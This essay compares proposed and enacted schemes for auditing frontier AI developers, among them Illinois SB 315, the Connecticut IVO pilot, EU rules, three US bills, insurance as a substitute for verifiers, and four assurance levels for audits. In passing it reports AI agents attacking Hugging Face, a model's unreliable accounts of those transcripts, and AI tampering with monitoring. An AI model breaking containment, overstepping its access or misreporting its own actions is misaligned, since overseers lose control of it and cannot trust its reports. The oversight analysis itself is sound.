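The table compares the main schemes. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that would certify that AI developers meet safety goals set by the state. The rows for the MONITOR and SAFE bills are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the row for California's SB 813 is based on *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). A dash means the source leaves that point open.

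| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Who gets the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs, unredacted | Developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Nothing automatic, but the attorney general can sue |
| Connecticut pilot (law, 2027–2030) | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Probably the developer | Depends on the IVO's programme | Developer; the state gets data and a yearly report | No certificate to show in court |
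| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | Developer, which often assesses itself | Developer | Technical documents, plus data and the model if needed | Developer; regulators can ask for it | The system can't go on sale |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Usually the developer | Model internals, and the version with the fewest safeguards | Developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Developer decides, but the European Commission can intervene |
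| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Unredacted records at any time | Developer; the Commerce Department if danger is imminent | Possible emergency order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | – (uses IVOs) | – | – | Government | No approval to release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government | Government | Evaluators work inside the company | Government | Commerce Secretary can block release |
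| California SB 813 (failed) | Developer, from accredited bodies | Developer | – | – | No shield from lawsuits |

### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators voted against it.

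An Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on what the auditor finds.

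That definition of independence rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer or gets a bonus for a clean report. But a developer that dislikes one year's audit can hire a different firm the next year. The Act doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client, or require the auditor's staff to wait before taking a job with the developer. It does require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and disclose their conflicts of interest. Standards written for financial accounts may not help much with AI, though, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing AI as nascent.

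The audit mostly measures a developer against its own rules, so a developer with lax rules could pass. But the section that auditors must check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor may be able to go further and check whether the published account of a model matches the private evidence. METR did something similar when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, though, and an auditor who wants to avoid a quarrel could easily rely on that exception.

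Auditors get unredacted material, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, after redacting trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The state also receives the redacted copy. The auditors, whom the developer hires, are therefore the only outsiders guaranteed to see all the evidence.

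If the auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit.

### Connecticut's pilot and Europe's two systems

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot scheme that runs from July 2027 to June 2030, for which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Each IVO proposes which risks it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that level. If a verified model later injures someone, the developer can show the IVO's certificate to the court. Developers can't use the certificate as a defence against the state, and they can't use it at all if they misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required.

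Because each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, developers may be able to choose between stricter and looser ones. The department has to catch this when it reads the applications. It can also withdraw approval later, for instance if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this reveals a flaw in the IVO's methods. Withdrawing approval could work for common injuries, which would happen often enough to show that an IVO was careless. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after the pilot starts, so the department will probably learn more about which companies took part than about whether certified models were safer.

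Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, check their own compliance. Some biometric systems need a check by a "notified body", a government-approved private assessor, if the developer hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing approval process, which often involves a notified body too. The developer normally picks and pays the notified body.

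General-purpose models such as chatbots fall under separate rules, and developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who sign the Code commit to having independent external evaluators assess any model that could pose a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators should get access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the black-box access most outsiders have had.

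The Code exempts developers from using external evaluators if they have shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. In both cases the developer makes the first judgment. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer in a hurry little reason to search hard. The European Commission can question these judgments. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

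### Three bills and an accord in Washington

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

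Under the July text, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO would therefore have to estimate both, and the developer would be the main source of information about them. A very useful model could also pass with more risk than a less useful one.

An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model's development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, with renewals. A developer that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. This would let the IVO take its warning directly to someone with the power to act, which Boeing's representatives could not do when they had doubts about MCAS.

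The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties like those in Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer release it unless the government intervened. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because under MONITOR the developer would have to wait for officials to decide.

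The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, separates the roles most completely. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

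The Trump administration has relied on an accord it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on 29 September. On 3 December the two sides agreed that each company would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is not binding and carries no penalty for missing a date. It could still have a lasting effect, because contracts that six companies sign in a hurry may become the model for later ones.

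### The argument over private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would decide what counts as safe enough and license private regulators, and developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, supports a similar system and compares it to bank supervision. Both start from the premise that officials understand AI models less well than the people who build them, and that a rule Congress writes this year may be useless by the next. Specialised private regulators would be closer to the technology and would compete to find better ways of testing it.

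Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation, praised the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law and for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also likes the bill's flexibility. Several states are interested. Virginia has told officials to study the idea, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in 2026.

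Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees that the government is badly placed to certify AI models. But he expects developers to shop for lenient verifiers, as bond issuers shopped for ratings before the financial crisis. Competition would then push standards down. A legal shield like the one in SB 813 would make this worse, because a developer would have a reason to do no more than the shield required.

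Supporters of IVOs answer that the government would take away a lenient verifier's licence. Weil replies that officials would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

This reply is too quick, because checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it, as the repeat measurements in Gujarat showed. Suppose an honest but unfavourable report would cost a verifier a client worth $5 million in future fees, and losing its licence for a false report would cost it $30 million. The verifier then has a financial reason to be honest if it expects officials to catch a false report more than about 17% of the time (5 ÷ 30). A small team of government experts might be able to catch that many.

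But there are so few frontier developers that one client could easily provide most of a verifier's income. If the client were worth $20 million of the $30 million, officials would have to catch more than two-thirds of false reports. Rating agencies seem to have had the same problem with the few big banks that created mortgage securities. Weil's worry about shopping is therefore more serious for AI than for an industry with hundreds of customers, even if the government has some experts of its own.

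### Insurers in the verifier's place

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. The law would require developers to carry a minimum level of liability insurance, and the insurer would assess a developer before selling it a policy. The insurer could employ the same kinds of specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm. If it judged a developer too leniently, it would have to pay the resulting claims.

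Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which is now paid by the manufacturers whose products it tests. Weil thinks the arrangement works there because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, so they want a mark they can trust. An AI model can harm people who never chose to use it, and its customers have less reason to care how strict the verifier was. Underwriters Laboratories also built its reputation while it worked for fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down.

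Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the whole developer, so that coverage keeps up with fast-changing models. A major training run, or a decision to make a model available for anyone to download, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by letting them examine the system. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost.

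Many insurers are now trying to exclude AI from their policies, so a legal requirement to buy insurance might at first lead to very high premiums or no offers of cover. Weil accepts that a developer who couldn't afford the premium might have to slow down or change course, and thinks the requirement would then be working as intended. Legislators may be less willing to accept this, especially if only the richest developers could afford cover.

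### Disasters too large to insure

Weil concedes that premiums would be a poor guide to the risk of extreme catastrophes, because the insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay the damages. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover. One model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and another has the same chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. The insurer can't pay more than $20 billion in either case, so it expects to pay $20 million a year on each policy and charges both developers the same premium. But the second model's expected harm is $16 billion a year, 800 times the first's.

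A safeguard that removed the second model's risk entirely would lower the premium by only $20 million. A developer that cared only about its own costs would reject the safeguard if it cost $30 million a year.

Weil's best answer is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. If the safeguard also cut ordinary claims by $200 million a year, the developer would pay up to $220 million for it. This argument seems right for containment, since controls that would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face would also help against agents with worse aims. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone design a pathogen might prevent a pandemic, but it would hardly reduce routine insurance claims.

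Developers could also shop around again, this time for a lenient insurer. An insurer that ignored the risk of a catastrophe could charge $20 million less than a careful rival. If that risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be about a 97.5% chance of 25 years passing without a catastrophe to expose the error. Trout's mutual would avoid this particular problem because it would have no rivals.

For these risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and pay damages for false ones, and would keep "targeted public oversight". But officials would then have to tell an honest estimate of 1 in 10,000 from a careless one, which would require much of the expertise that Weil doubts they could bring to supervising IVOs.

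Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Ten developers with $100 billion each could together pay $1 trillion, a sixteenth of the loss in the example. Another suggestion is for courts to award punitive damages after a near miss. If an accident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning into the $16 trillion disaster, damages of $16 billion would reflect the danger, and a rich developer could pay them. But a court would have to estimate that chance, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The risk of owing $16 billion would also give the developer a much stronger reason to conceal the near miss.

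### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* examines how much an auditor would need to see before outsiders could rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access granted at the level below. Ball, Weil and Fathom's Bri Treece contributed to the paper, though contributors didn't have to agree with every claim.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
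|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to model internals, test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, safety-related messages, any decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
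| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly trusts what the developer says. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, which could reveal that the developer had published only its favourable results. The top level is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

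They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the developer. A developer might secure its public chatbot well but leave its training computers exposed. An auditor conducting an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 would have had no reason to examine the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face the next month.

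The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale. The auditor's access to internal documents could match AAL-2, but the law doesn't require testing any models, so an auditor could meet the legal standard by reading documents and interviewing staff.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks it

The rules on financial ties get stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor only has to disclose its conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it must also avoid depending too much on one client, and its staff must wait before moving to or from an AI company. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms for every audit, so that a developer can't look for an auditor who will accept worse terms.

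They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In Illinois, SB 315 already charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that charge and let the state choose the auditors, which would copy the central fund in Gujarat. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor would no longer lose income by displeasing one of them.

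Evaluators have also begun to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of a third-party evaluation. A shared minimum helps an evaluator refuse a bad contract because the developer can't get easier terms from another member, though the developer can still hire a firm outside the group.

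Brundage and colleagues would therefore have a public-interest body oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also carry out the sample checks that would deter IVOs from being lenient.

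Such a body would need experts, as would auditors, insurers and the government. The shortage of these experts is the most serious practical objection to all of these schemes. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI, and six companies now have to find auditors before January. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a lead auditor hire specialists from several organisations, which would spread the existing experts across more audits without increasing their number.

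Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. If a developer spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $5 million audit would add roughly 0.15% to its average annual spending of about $3.3 billion. The price may matter more where the law is weak. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for skipping the first audit is $1 million, about the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. A developer would probably still comply to protect its reputation, but it has little financial reason to buy a thorough audit when a cheaper one satisfies the law.

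Companies also object to handing over secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the audit and data-sharing rules in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements can address much of this concern. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of the Hugging Face transcripts, which suggests that auditors should be able to check some of the AI summaries against the originals.

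If government evaluators did the assessments, developers could no longer choose and pay their assessors, but the evaluators could still come to share the company's views, particularly if they hoped to work there later. FAA managers overruled their own engineers on the 787 even though Boeing paid them no fee. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry. A similar report on government evaluators could show how many had left for AI companies and how often managers had overruled them.
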